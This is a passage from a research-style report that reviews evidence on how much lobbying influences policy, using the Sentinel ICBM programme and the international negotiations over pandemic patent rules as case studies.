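A study of a single bill may have picked an unusual one. To avoid this, Leech and colleagues drew a random sample of organisations from the lobbying register, weighted towards the more active, and asked each which issue it had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, some famous and some obscure. They conducted more than 300 interviews and identified 214 sides, each made up of everyone, inside or outside government, who wanted the same outcome. They then recorded which sides had got what they wanted by the end of that Congress, and again two years later.

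A group's resources barely predicted whether it succeeded. The correlation between success and any resource, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and former officials on the payroll, never reached 0.10, where zero means no relationship and one a perfect match. When the researchers compared the sides on each issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the book from the same project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) report that 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

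A lobbying campaign can fail even when it is well funded and nobody organises against it. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They had money, a former White House counsel and nearly 100 allied groups. The House passed their bill with only two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, so supporters attached the measure to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the tax cut no longer had much chance of passing.

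The companies' allies included consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, which said their members had unusually high long-distance bills. Such mixed alliances help explain the weak correlations between wealth and lobbying success. When drug companies and AIDS activists lobbied together for public funding of medicines, each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. Both won, so the difference in their wealth could not predict the result.

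These findings are good evidence that the richest side cannot simply buy a change in the law, but weaker evidence that money does not matter. The issues all came from lobbyists, so any that companies had kept off the agenda were unlikely to appear. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories, in which case a company that successfully defends it is still benefiting from past lobbying. Only 17 of the 98 issues involved no active conflict. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, who include three members of the original team, have since written that businesses can get what they want when nobody opposes them, or when their opponents "can't fight every battle". That description fits a technical rule about warheads or laboratories better than a national argument over taxes.

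### How a small effect can repay the cost

Kang tried to measure the effect of lobbying itself, accounting for how companies choose where to lobby. In Kang's model, each of the four energy industries decides how much to spend on lobbying over a policy based on what the policy is worth to it, how likely it is to pass anyway and what the other industries will do. Kang then looked for the parameter values with which the model best reproduced the spending and the laws of 2007 and 2008.

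On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points, and the largest effect on any policy was about 0.4 points. The effects were small partly because, when both sides lobbied, they cancelled out about 20 per cent of each other's work. But even an unopposed supporter would have got little for its money.

Companies could still profit, because the policies were worth so much. Lobbying pays if

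Δp × V > C,

where Δp is the change in the chance of getting the desired result, V is what that result is worth and C is the cost of lobbying. By Kang's estimates, the average policy was worth $802 million to the coal industry, which spent $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on. Dividing the cost by the value gives a break-even change of about 0.036 percentage points, or one chance in 2,750. A change of 0.4 points would be worth $3.2 million, 11 times the cost. A full percentage point would be worth $8 million, or more than 27 times the cost.

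Even with a change of 0.4 percentage points, lobbying would decide the outcome for only one policy in 250. The industry would profit on average but could almost never identify a law that it had changed.

Kang puts the average return at between 137 and 152 per cent for the four industries, which means a dollar of lobbying brought back the dollar plus about $1.40. Kang's model suggests an answer to Tullock's puzzle, because the first dollars spent have the largest effect. A lone supporter who spends $1,000 raises a policy's chances by 0.005 percentage points, and one who spends $3 million raises them by 0.05 points. Spending 3,000 times as much therefore has only ten times the effect. A company can earn a high return on its lobbying as a whole and still have no reason to spend another dollar.

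The estimates are rough, and the value of an average policy to the coal industry could plausibly be anywhere from $195 million to $5.3 billion. Kang also had to infer these values by assuming that companies spend sensibly, so the model could hardly have found that lobbying was a waste of money. The estimates get some support from 27 policies that listed a sum of federal spending, mostly on renewable energy. These averaged $736 million, close to the model's estimate of $770 million for policies aimed at the renewable industry.

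Blocking a policy seems to be easier than passing one. In Kang's main estimates, $3 million spent by a lone opponent cuts the chances of an otherwise certain policy by 1.2 percentage points, far more than the same sum can add for a supporter. The margin of error includes no effect, and the gap disappears in another version of the model. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because a supporter has to win in committee, on the floor of both chambers and at the president's desk, while an opponent can stop the policy at any of these stages.

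Lobbying over a single major bill can have a much larger effect. The economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author studied the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. They estimated how much each company stood to gain or lose from how its share price moved as the bill's odds changed in a prediction market, then compared those sums with the companies' lobbying on the bill. Lobbying lowered the bill's chances by up to 12 percentage points and earned companies an average return of more than 400 per cent, according to the summary in EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*.

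That is more than 200 times Kang's average effect. The two studies differ in both method and subject. Most of Kang's 538 policies never reached the floor of either chamber, whereas Waxman-Markey was a close contest with enormous sums at stake. An average across hundreds of minor provisions is a poor guide to lobbying's effect on the few decisions that matter most.

### What connections and donations buy

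Some researchers have avoided elaborate models by studying events that change one thing about a lobbyist and leave the rest the same. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) studied former Senate staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator they used to work for retires or loses an election, these lobbyists lose a contact in office but know as much about policy as before. De Figueiredo and Richter report that the lobbyists' revenue fell by 23 per cent, so clients were evidently paying for access to the senator, or at least for the appearance of it.

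Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found something similar by following lobbyists over time. When a politician moved to a committee that handled quite different subjects, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to change subjects too, which someone selling only expertise would have had little reason to do. The researchers also found some evidence that expertise matters, since lobbyists who specialised in one subject were more likely to reach politicians of the opposite party. In a field such as warhead design or vaccine manufacturing, the effects of contacts and expertise would be hard to tell apart, because a former official brings both.

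Donors also get better access. In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Random assignment rules out other explanations, such as donors caring more or being better informed. However, the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed how politicians voted.

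Investors seem to believe that lobbying benefits companies. When Congress tightened its rules on lobbying in 2007, *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* finds, the more a company had lobbied, the more its share price fell around the time the law passed. The falls show what shareholders expected to lose, which may be more or less than companies had gained from lobbying.

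### Is the influence harmful?

For decades political scientists could not demonstrate that lobbying worked, though the public was sure it did. *How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025), a review of the research, argues that better data and methods for isolating causes have closed this gap within the last ten years. It finds evidence that lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, and change officials' positions by giving them information. Lobbyists also succeed by mobilising citizens or building coalitions, which older theories tended to neglect.

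As the review says, recent studies establish that lobbying has influence in particular settings, but that does not mean researchers can now trace its influence through to a finished law. In slides for a 2026 talk, Garlick (*Behind closed doors*) says of interest groups that "we know little about how they influence legislation".

Even if lobbying influences policy, it does not necessarily harm the public. To measure any harm, a researcher would need to know what the government would have done without lobbying, and how much better or worse off the public would have been. Bombardini and Trebbi call a full assessment of this kind one of the most elusive questions in the field, and warn readers not to expect a verdict on whether lobbying is good or bad. Six years later, Garlick and colleagues still conclude that lobbying can both help and damage democratic representation.

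Research on the Waxman-Markey climate bill is one of the few attempts to estimate lobbying's harm in dollars. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. That figure depends on an estimate of the damage done by greenhouse gases, which economists still dispute after decades of work.

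### How industry can win without lobbying

All of these studies rely on observing lobbying, but in Groll and O'Halloran's model, an industry can get everything it wants from an agency without lobbying.

An agency proposes a rule, and the industry then decides how hard to fight it. Its effort might include technical analyses, testimony or lawsuits, so the model covers more than disclosed lobbying. Suppose a rule's strength is a number, with 0 meaning no regulation. The agency wants a final rule of 10 and the industry wants 0. If the agency proposes *p* and the industry makes an effort *e*, the final rule is *p* − *e*. (The full model adds outside shocks and limits on the agency's discretion, which this example leaves out.)

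The industry wants to minimise the burden of the rule, which is the square of its final strength, plus the cost of fighting it, which is α*e*². If α is 1, the total is (*p* − *e*)² + *e*², which is smallest when *e* is half of *p*. The industry therefore halves the strength of any proposed rule.

The agency knows this in advance. It dislikes missing its target of 10, and it may also dislike the fight, which costs it β for every unit of the industry's effort. If the final rule is *x*, the industry's effort is also *x*, so the agency minimises (*x* − 10)² + β*x*. The results depend on how painful the agency finds the fight:

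| Cost of a fight to the agency (β) | Proposed rule | Industry's effort | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agency that does not mind a fight proposes twice as much regulation as it wants, lets the industry bargain it down, and ends up with exactly the rule it wanted. The industry lobbies heavily but does not change the outcome. An agency that strongly wants to avoid a fight proposes no regulation, so the industry gets its ideal outcome without lobbying. In a comparison of such agencies, the strictest rule would come from the one that faced the most lobbying.

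In general, the final rule equals the agency's target minus β/(2α), or zero if that is negative. Cheaper lobbying therefore has the same effect as a more timid agency. If β is 10 and the cost of lobbying halves, so that α is 0.5, the final rule falls from 5 to 0 and the visible effort also falls to zero.

Groll and O'Halloran suggest a convenient definition of capture, in which an agency is captured if the threat of lobbying is enough to make it give way. This is narrower than Carpenter and Moss's test, because the agency's target of 10 need not be what the public interest requires. Capture in this sense is also hard to detect, because an agency that believed no rule was necessary would also propose 0, and the industry would again spend nothing. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the agency's officials wanted before they considered the industry's reaction, perhaps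 from early drafts or internal memos.

The model has one industry and no opposing groups, and it assumes that the agency can predict the industry's response perfectly. Its exact numbers also depend on the squared costs. But the basic mechanism requires only that officials can see a fight coming and would rather avoid it.

A legislature can respond by appointing a regulator who is stricter than it is. If Congress wants a final rule of 10 and expects pressure to lower it by 5, it should appoint someone who wants 15. But the industry can lobby Congress too. In the model, a Congress that puts 80 per cent of its weight on policy and 20 per cent on contributions sets its own default rule at 8 instead of 10.

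## How have weapons contractors shaped nuclear weapons policy?

US weapons contractors lobby for nuclear programmes that the Pentagon, most of Congress and presidents of both parties also want, which makes the contractors' influence hard to isolate. They have probably had more effect on the size and pace of spending than on the decision to keep nuclear weapons. Sentinel, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that Northrop Grumman is developing for the US Air Force, is a good test case. Its estimated cost rose by 81 per cent in four years, but the House of Representatives and its Armed Services Committee have repeatedly voted down proposals to pause it.

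The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, including $69.2 billion by the United States (ExchangeMonitor, *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025*, 2026). ICAN also estimates that companies' revenue from nuclear weapons work was at least $38 billion.

### Why land-based missiles are disputed

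The Sentinel missile will replace the Minuteman III. The Air Force has 400 Minuteman IIIs on duty and 450 underground silos for them, around bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Submarines and bombers carry the rest of the country's long-range nuclear weapons, and officials call the three forces the triad. The Air Force plans to buy 659 Sentinels, according to *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (Liang, 2024). It must also replace more than 600 facilities across five states, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026).

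Critics mainly object that silo-based ICBMs push a president to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. An attacker knows where every silo is, and a missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive. Once officers have detected and checked an attack, the president may have only minutes to fire the ICBMs or risk losing them. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president can hold their missiles back until the facts are clear.

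On 3 June 1980, US warning systems reported 220 incoming Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, estimated that he had three minutes to decide whether to tell President Carter, who would then have four minutes to decide whether to launch. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had caused it. The Quincy Institute's *Inside the ICBM Lobby* recounts the incident, drawing on a book by the former defence secretary William Perry and the analyst Tom Collina. Perry and Collina count three major US false alarms and two Russian ones.

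Supporters reply that an enemy who wanted to disarm the United States would have to destroy hundreds of hardened silos, which makes a surprise attack far less attractive. They also value having three kinds of nuclear force, known as the triad, because a technical fault or enemy breakthrough that disabled one would leave the others working. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration concluded that the country still needed a modernised triad to deter attack and reassure allies.

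Much of the dispute depends on whether a deliberate first strike is more likely than a false alarm. Perry and Collina think a false alarm is a much greater danger. Neither building Sentinel nor cancelling it while keeping the Minuteman would change the pressure to launch on warning, because both missiles are based in silos.

### How two bidders became one

In August 2017 the Air Force dropped Lockheed Martin from the competition and gave Boeing and Northrop contracts of $349 million and $329 million for early design work. Soon afterwards Northrop announced that it would buy Orbital ATK for $9.2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Orbital was one of only two US makers of large solid rocket motors. Boeing did not think the other maker could supply the whole programme, so it faced having to buy motors, an essential part of the missile, from Northrop.

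Boeing had complained about the motors for more than a year when the Air Force issued its final request for bids in July 2019. The Air Force gave the companies 60 extra days and allowed them to bid jointly, but it did nothing about the motors. Boeing withdrew within days, as Defense News' *Boeing drops from next generation ICBM competition* (2019) describes. Three months earlier, the general in charge of the missile force had said that competition would save "billions" over the weapon's life. According to Arms Control Today, no development contract of this size was known to have been awarded without competition. Northrop won the contract in September 2020, for $13.3 billion.

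The contractors' interests conflicted in this episode. Boeing, one of the country's largest defence lobbyists, got almost nothing for its complaints. Northrop gained its advantage by buying a supplier. The lack of a competitor may have weakened the Air Force's position in negotiating the price, though officials attribute most of the later cost growth to silos and construction.

### The cost breach of 2024

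Under a law known as the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must cancel a major weapons programme if its cost per unit rises by 25 per cent or more over the baseline, unless a senior official certifies that:

- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would meet the military's requirements;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
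- its managers can control costs from now on.

The Air Force told Congress in January 2024 that Sentinel had passed the threshold. In July William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, certified it on all five points. He also withdrew "Milestone B", the approval a programme needs to enter full development, and told the Air Force to restructure the work. The Department of Defense put the cost of a modified programme at $140.9 billion. Without the modifications it would have been $160 billion. Both estimates are in 2020 dollars and exclude the warhead, which Liang puts at another $15.9 billion. The $140.9 billion figure implies that the estimate in 2020 was about $78 billion. Critics often quote $315 billion, which covers the missile's whole life.

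The reviewers considered keeping the Minuteman until 2070, putting missiles on road vehicles, combining different kinds of basing, and adapting the navy's Trident missile for use on land. They rejected the main alternatives because these would have cost more or failed to meet requirements. The Trident option would have saved little money, and a single fault could have disabled missiles both on land and at sea. Representative John Garamendi of California, a persistent critic of the programme, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked what it would cost to keep the Minuteman until 2030, 2040 or 2050. The Pentagon did not consider those dates, and it published no report on the review.

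The choice of date mattered because making a missile last until 2070 is much harder than making one last until 2040. The wording of the law also mattered because it measures alternatives against the military's existing requirements. If the requirement is for hundreds of modern missiles in silos, few alternatives can meet it. Garamendi complained that nobody had asked whether the country needs a land-based force of this size. Contractors who wanted to influence the outcome would have done better to start earlier, when officials were writing the requirements.

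### What Congress has voted on

In September 2021 the House voted 299 to 118 against an amendment from Garamendi to pause the new missile for a year and keep the Minuteman until 2040, according to Army Times' *Next gen ICBM survives defunding attempt in House* (2021). A similar proposal lost by 309 to 118 in July 2022, according to Defense Daily's *House Votes Down NDAA Amendment To Stop Development Of Future Sentinel ICBM*. Democrats held the House during both votes, so about 100 of them must have declined to support each proposal.

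Later attempts to delay Sentinel's funding failed in the House Armed Services Committee. In 2024, after the cost breach, the committee blocked another pause, according to the Office of Rep. John Garamendi. The closest vote came in 2025, when an attempt to postpone Sentinel's share of a $150 billion defence package failed 30 to 25, according to Defense Daily's *Garamendi Amendment To Delay Sentinel Fails*.

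Congress has also made the missile force harder to shrink. Every annual defence act since fiscal year 2017 has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs. In December 2025 Congress made that minimum permanent law and added a minimum of 450 silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Opponents of the minimums must now pass a repeal, rather than persuade Congress to leave a clause out of the yearly bill. Garamendi proposed a repeal in June 2026, but the committee voted it down after opponents of the repeal pointed to growing nuclear threats from Russia and China, according to Salem (2026), in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*.

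Congress has sometimes resisted the Air Force's funding requests. For fiscal 2025 it cut Sentinel's funding from $3.7 billion to $3.2 billion, and the Pentagon then moved $1.2 billion of that to other programmes while it reconsidered its plans (Liang 2025, *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget*). Legislators have since demanded quarterly briefings on how the money is spent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Trims USAF's Nuclear Spending in '26 Spending Package*.

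### Where the programme stood at the end of 2026

The Sentinel ICBM's budget for fiscal 2026 is $5.3 billion, according to Liang and Flatoff (2026), *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*. That is more than two and a half times what was left for it the year before. The figure for 2027 is $4.6 billion, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Funds $4.6 Billion Sentinel ICBM Ballistic Missile To Replace Minuteman III*. A House proposal in May 2026 would let the Air Force move money into Sentinel and the Minuteman from programmes unrelated to ICBMs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Air Force could transfer funds to ICBMs from other programs* (2026).

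The Air Force originally planned to refit the Minuteman silos for the Sentinel missile, but it has since found them too degraded and intends to dig 450 new ones. Up to 120 of these may go on land it does not yet own (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

The Air Force expects Sentinel's first test flight in 2027, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considers March 2028 more likely. The missile is expected to enter service in the early 2030s instead of May 2029, the original target. The Air Force promised to regain Milestone B approval by the end of 2026. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that approval was near on 5 December but had not yet been granted. The new cost figures were not ready in September, so Congress has kept funding the programme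 for more than two years without an updated price.

### What the missile's contractors spend on influence

Northrop and its ten largest Sentinel subcontractors spent $226 million on lobbying over four election cycles, from 2018 to 2024, by the Quincy Institute's count. They gave another $87 million to candidates for Congress, and in 2024 they employed 275 lobbyists. The totals cover everything these companies lobby about, and the institute notes that some of the lobbyists do not work on ICBMs. Northrop has by far the most at stake in Sentinel but employed 31 of the lobbyists, compared with 72 at General Dynamics, which is best known for submarines and tanks.

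The institute takes a side in this debate, arguing that submarines and bombers are more than enough to deter a nuclear attack, that ICBMs make accidental war more likely, and that the government should judge the missile on its merits rather than on special-interest lobbying. Anyone can check the institute's totals against public filings, so they deserve more trust than its interpretations of politicians' motives.

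Members of both parties on the two congressional subcommittees that oversee nuclear forces received $3.8 million from the 11 companies. Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican who has long argued for more nuclear weapons, got $305,000, and Seth Moulton, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, got $115,000.

Sentinel's most committed defenders are the Senate ICBM Coalition, a group of senators from Montana, North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, which host missile bases or major work on the programme. The institute says the coalition received about $443,000, of which $184,000 went to Jon Tester of Montana, who then chaired the subcommittee that writes the defence budget. The other seven senators together received about $259,000, the same as Mark Kelly of Arizona alone. However, *Meet the army of lobbyists behind $2 trillion nuclear weapons boost*, published in the institute's own online magazine,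 Responsible Statecraft, puts the coalition's total at more than $3 million over the same four cycles. Either the two figures measure different things or one is wrong. If the lower figure is right, contractors gave fairly little to the senators who already supported Sentinel.

### Former officials and funded experts

Most of the 275 lobbyists previously held influential jobs in government, according to the institute. Northrop's included Bud Cramer, who spent 18 years as a congressman from Alabama and sat on the House subcommittee for defence spending. Northrop paid $640,000 for Cramer's work over six years. His former chief of staff also lobbied for the company. Hiring such people clearly gives contractors access and knowledge of how budgets get written, but no one has traced a particular Sentinel decision to it.

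The revolving door may matter more when former officials write the advice. In 2023 a nuclear strategy commission set up by Congress called for a broad build-up. It wanted the new ICBMs as quickly as possible, and wanted the Pentagon to explore putting several warheads on each and moving some around by road. Nine of the 12 commissioners had ties to the arms industry. One co-chair, the former senator Jon Kyl, had been a paid lobbyist for Northrop. He told a Senate hearing that the commission had not estimated what its proposals would cost. The defence act for fiscal 2026 again requires annual briefings on carrying out the commission's advice, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

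The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't prove that Northrop's money produced the advice. The institute itself calls Kyl a lifelong opponent of nuclear arms control. A company has good reason to hire someone who already agrees with it, and Congress chose commissioners whose views were well known.

Weapons contractors also fund think tanks. Two of the commissioners worked at the Hudson Institute, which takes money from Lockheed Martin and Northrop. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, where Turner called in June 2024 for decades of nuclear modernisation, has received well over $1 million from nuclear weapons producers, according to Responsible Statecraft. Critics of the missile have funders too. The Federation of American Scientists credits its article on the defence act partly to Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, though Ploughshares does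 not stand to win a contract. Such funding probably affects which experts can afford to work on a subject full-time more than it affects what any of them thinks.

### Do contributions change votes on defence?

Legislators who vote for more defence spending get more money from the industry. In 2022, members of the Armed Services Committees who voted to increase the budget had received an average of $151,722 each, against $42,967 for those who voted no. These figures come from *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants a smaller Pentagon budget. They are simple averages, so they don't show whether the money influenced the votes or was given because of them.

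Some of the causation runs from budgets to donations, with contractors giving more when there is more to win. Tripathi (2000), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, studied defence contractors' contributions to House members from 1980 to 1994, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for some companies' choice not to give. The size of the defence budget was a main reason why contractors, individually and as an industry, became more or less active in politics.

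Party and ideology predict defence votes better than money does. The War Prevention Initiative summarises a study in which party was the factor most closely related to votes on military spending. Contributions from interest groups and a larger number of veterans in the district also made a vote in favour more likely. *Polarized Defense* (Knights, 2025) compares House votes on the annual defence bill from 1989 to 2022 with a standard measure of members' ideology. Members further from the centre were much more likely to vote no, especially after 2002.

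The influence of district interests is harder to determine. Most researchers have concluded that they matter less than ideology in votes on foreign and defence policy. Fordham (2008) objects that these researchers counted only the benefits of supplying the military, when a district may also have an economic stake in the purposes the military serves. Fordham adds that the effect of ideology has changed greatly over time, so a result from one decade may not hold in the next. Bartels (1991) found that voters' opinions also strongly affected House votes during President Reagan's defence build-up.

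Selling (2023) points out in *Either with Us or Against Us* that most attempts to link companies' donations to votes in Congress have looked only at the members who received the money. The Sentinel missile's contractors present a further difficulty because they give to almost every member, including 92 of the 100 senators and 413 of the 435 House members in 2024. If their giving was anywhere near as broad in 2022, most of the 118 members who voted to halt the missile had also taken their money.

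### Jobs, doctrine and foreign rivals

Local jobs explain the 400-missile minimum better than Northrop's lobbying. Congress first passed the minimum before the Air Force had chosen a company to build the new missile, and it protects the bases whichever missile is in the silos. Tester said that "the folks at Malmstrom", Montana's missile base, were counting on Congress.

Jobs are a weaker explanation for Sentinel itself. The bases would keep their staff if the Minuteman stayed in service, so only the jobs developing and building the new missile depend on Sentinel. Northrop says development will create 10,000 jobs. Utah's government says the state could gain up to 2,250 over 20 years, but the state and the company have refused to release the subsidy agreement that contains the hiring targets. Even if both numbers are right, they are small for a country with more than 160 million workers. Eight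 senators from four states can protect a programme that their colleagues do not mind, but they cannot secure 299 votes in the House.

Strategic doctrine explains more of that support. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about a new nuclear cruise missile, yet both backed Sentinel. The belief that deterrence needs a triad is decades older than the programme. That belief isn't wholly independent of industry, since contractors fund some of the institutions that teach and defend it. However, counting lobbyists can't show whether industry influence over half a century amounts to cultural capture.

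Rivalry with China helps to explain why support for the programme held once costs rose, but not why the programme began, because researchers revealed China's large new missile fields only in 2021, after Northrop had won its contract. Russia was modernising its missiles throughout this period. None of these explanations fits public opinion well. In a 2020 University of Maryland poll, 61 per cent of Americans supported phasing out ICBMs, though few of them are likely to vote on the issue.

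Sentinel does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proven capture. The contractors certainly meant to keep the programme going. But whether the programme departs from the public interest depends on how one weighs the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a first strike, and no one has shown that the Pentagon would have chosen differently without the lobbying.

### Which decisions could lobbying have changed?

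Lobbying is unlikely to have decided the House votes of 2021 and 2022. Supporters of a pause would have needed 91 more members to change sides in 2021 and 96 in 2022. Lobbying could more plausibly have decided the 2025 committee vote, which three members could have reversed, and the committee is one of those that contractors court most carefully. But if supporters of a pause had won that vote, they would only have delayed some of the money, and the rest of Congress could have restored it.

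Lobbying would need only a small effect to repay the contractors. If they make a 10 per cent profit on the $141 billion Sentinel programme, they will earn about $14 billion. The $226 million they spent on lobbying, on all subjects, would therefore pay for itself if it raised Sentinel's chance of survival by 1.6 percentage points. An effect of that size is plausible. It is larger than any Kang found for energy policies, but far smaller than the 13 points that researchers attributed to lobbying on the Waxman-Markey climate bill.

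Lobbying could more easily have affected decisions that few people watched: the yearly sums, the minimum numbers of missiles and silos, the terms of the contract, and the failure to estimate the cost of a shorter life for the Minuteman. It may also have affected decisions about the nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines that the first Trump administration proposed in 2018. President Biden opposed the missile, but Congress kept it going and set a date for its deployment. For fiscal 2026 Congress authorised $210 million in ordinary funding that the Pentagon had not requested, on top of $2 billion from a separate act. The Biden administration's doctrine cannot explain why Congress overruled it, but support from hawkish legislators and military officers might, even without any help from contractors.

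### When contractors lost

Contractors have lost nuclear business before, most clearly over the MX missile. Lindsay's *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* includes the MX among four weapons it uses to examine the influence of Congress. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners would not know which to hit. The construction alone would have been worth billions of dollars. Ranchers fought the plan, and in 1981 the Mormon Church came out against it. President Reagan dropped the shelters that year and later asked for 100 missiles in existing silos, but Congress approved only 50.

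The contractors still sold 50 missiles, so their defeat was only partial. The episode is also more evidence that local interests are powerful. Utah helped stop a missile system that would have taken over much of its desert, and it now defends one that brings it factory and engineering jobs.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Without that cap, the United States could put several warheads on each silo missile, which would make every silo a more valuable target and increase the pressure to launch on warning. In June Garamendi asked the House Armed Services Committee to order a review of how Sentinel and other new weapons fit into a world without the treaty, but the committee refused.

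Responsible Statecraft connects Turner's opposition to extending New START with the $305,000 from missile contractors. This is weak evidence that the industry helped end the treaty, because Turner sits in the House, which does not vote on treaties. New START also allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

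## How has the drug industry shaped international pandemic rules?

Since 2020 governments have twice negotiated over whether drug companies should have to share their patents and manufacturing know-how in a pandemic. Both times they created almost no new obligation to share, which is what the companies wanted. The companies have accepted more on supply. Under the 2025 Pandemic Agreement, participating companies would reserve a fifth of their production for the World Health Organization (WHO) during a pandemic. Wealthy governments with large drug industries mostly took positions similar to the companies' own, so it is hard to say how much difference lobbying made.

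### The proposed patent waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend parts of its intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, for the length of the COVID-19 pandemic. TRIPS requires WTO members to protect patents and trade secrets. With a waiver, a country could have let its own manufacturers copy a patented vaccine or treatment without breaking trade law. The WHO had opened a voluntary alternative, a pool for COVID-19 technology, in May 2020. But manufacturers rejected the pool once they had vaccines, as the medicines lawyer Ellen 't Hoen recounts in Greenup, Morich and colleagues' *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025).

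The Trump administration and other wealthy governments opposed the waiver. In May 2021 the Biden administration announced its support, but only for vaccines. The WTO decides by consensus, so American support was not enough to pass the proposal while other governments still objected.

The decision members finally adopted in June 2022 was much narrower. It mostly restated rights they already had, though it relaxed some of the conditions on compulsory licensing, in which a government lets another company make a patented product without the owner's consent. It applied only to vaccines, for five years, and did not cover know-how, the unpatented detail of how to run a production line. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add treatments and tests. In February 2024 the WTO declared that they could not agree.

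### What a count of lobbyists can show

Opponents of the waiver hired nearly 90 per cent of the more than 500 lobbyists who worked on it in Washington between 2021 and mid-2024, according to Public Citizen's *Industry Lobbyists Work to Influence U.S. Position in Critical Global Health Negotiations*. In 2022, the busiest year, the opponents' lobbyists outnumbered the supporters' by 32 to 1. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most (72), followed by the drug makers' association PhRMA (64) and Pfizer (54). All 12 organisations that hired ten or more lobbyists opposed the waiver.

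These numbers are good evidence of who cared about the waiver and could afford to lobby on it, but they are a poor measure of effort. A person who lobbied for both Pfizer and PhRMA counts twice, and someone who mentioned the waiver at one meeting counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. The 32 to 1 ratio is also a peak. Over the whole period, the ratio was roughly 15 to 1. Public Citizen, which supported the waiver, could identify a clear position for 95 per cent of the lobbyists, and about 6 per cent were supporters.

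The count does not measure what the lobbying achieved. Companies suffered their worst defeat in Washington in May 2021, when the US government began supporting the waiver, and they hired the most lobbyists the year after. They may well have done so because they had lost. The later lobbying could have made US negotiators readier to accept a weak deal, but much of the remaining opposition came from other governments, and US filings do not cover lobbying in their capitals. Two dozen organisations still listed the waiver in their filings for the second quarter of 2024, after the talks had failed. Public Citizen treats this as sustained opposition, though some of the organisations may only have been monitoring the issue.

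### Were patents the bottleneck?

The industry doubts that patents held back the response. In its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026), the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), the industry's international trade association, argues that the main bottlenecks have consistently been "related to financing, regulation, and delivery – not supply". On this view, a country without refrigerated storage, trained staff or a working regulator gains little from the right to copy a vaccine.

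The argument is partly sound. Even 't Hoen, who favours stronger powers to override patents, says that know-how is essential for making vaccines, and a patent waiver alone would not have supplied it. But this is also a reason to share know-how as well as patents, and the large companies mostly refused requests for that too.

Short supply appears to have held back vaccination in poor countries in 2021, despite the claim that supply was not the problem. When the WHO's director-general and others wrote to the G20 governments that year, high-income countries had administered 133 vaccine doses per 100 people and low-income countries had administered four. Rich countries had bought first, and some had bought far more than they needed. Weak delivery systems can explain part of the gap, but buying early would have brought little advantage if there had been enough doses for everyone.

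The industry's case is weakest for treatments. Other manufacturers can often copy a pill without the inventor's help, so compulsory licensing suits treatments much better than vaccines, as 't Hoen points out. Yet the 2022 decision covered vaccines and left treatments out.

### How the Pandemic Agreement changed between drafts

While the waiver talks continued, WHO members were negotiating a treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, adopted it in May 2025. Slovakia forced a vote in committee, where 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained.

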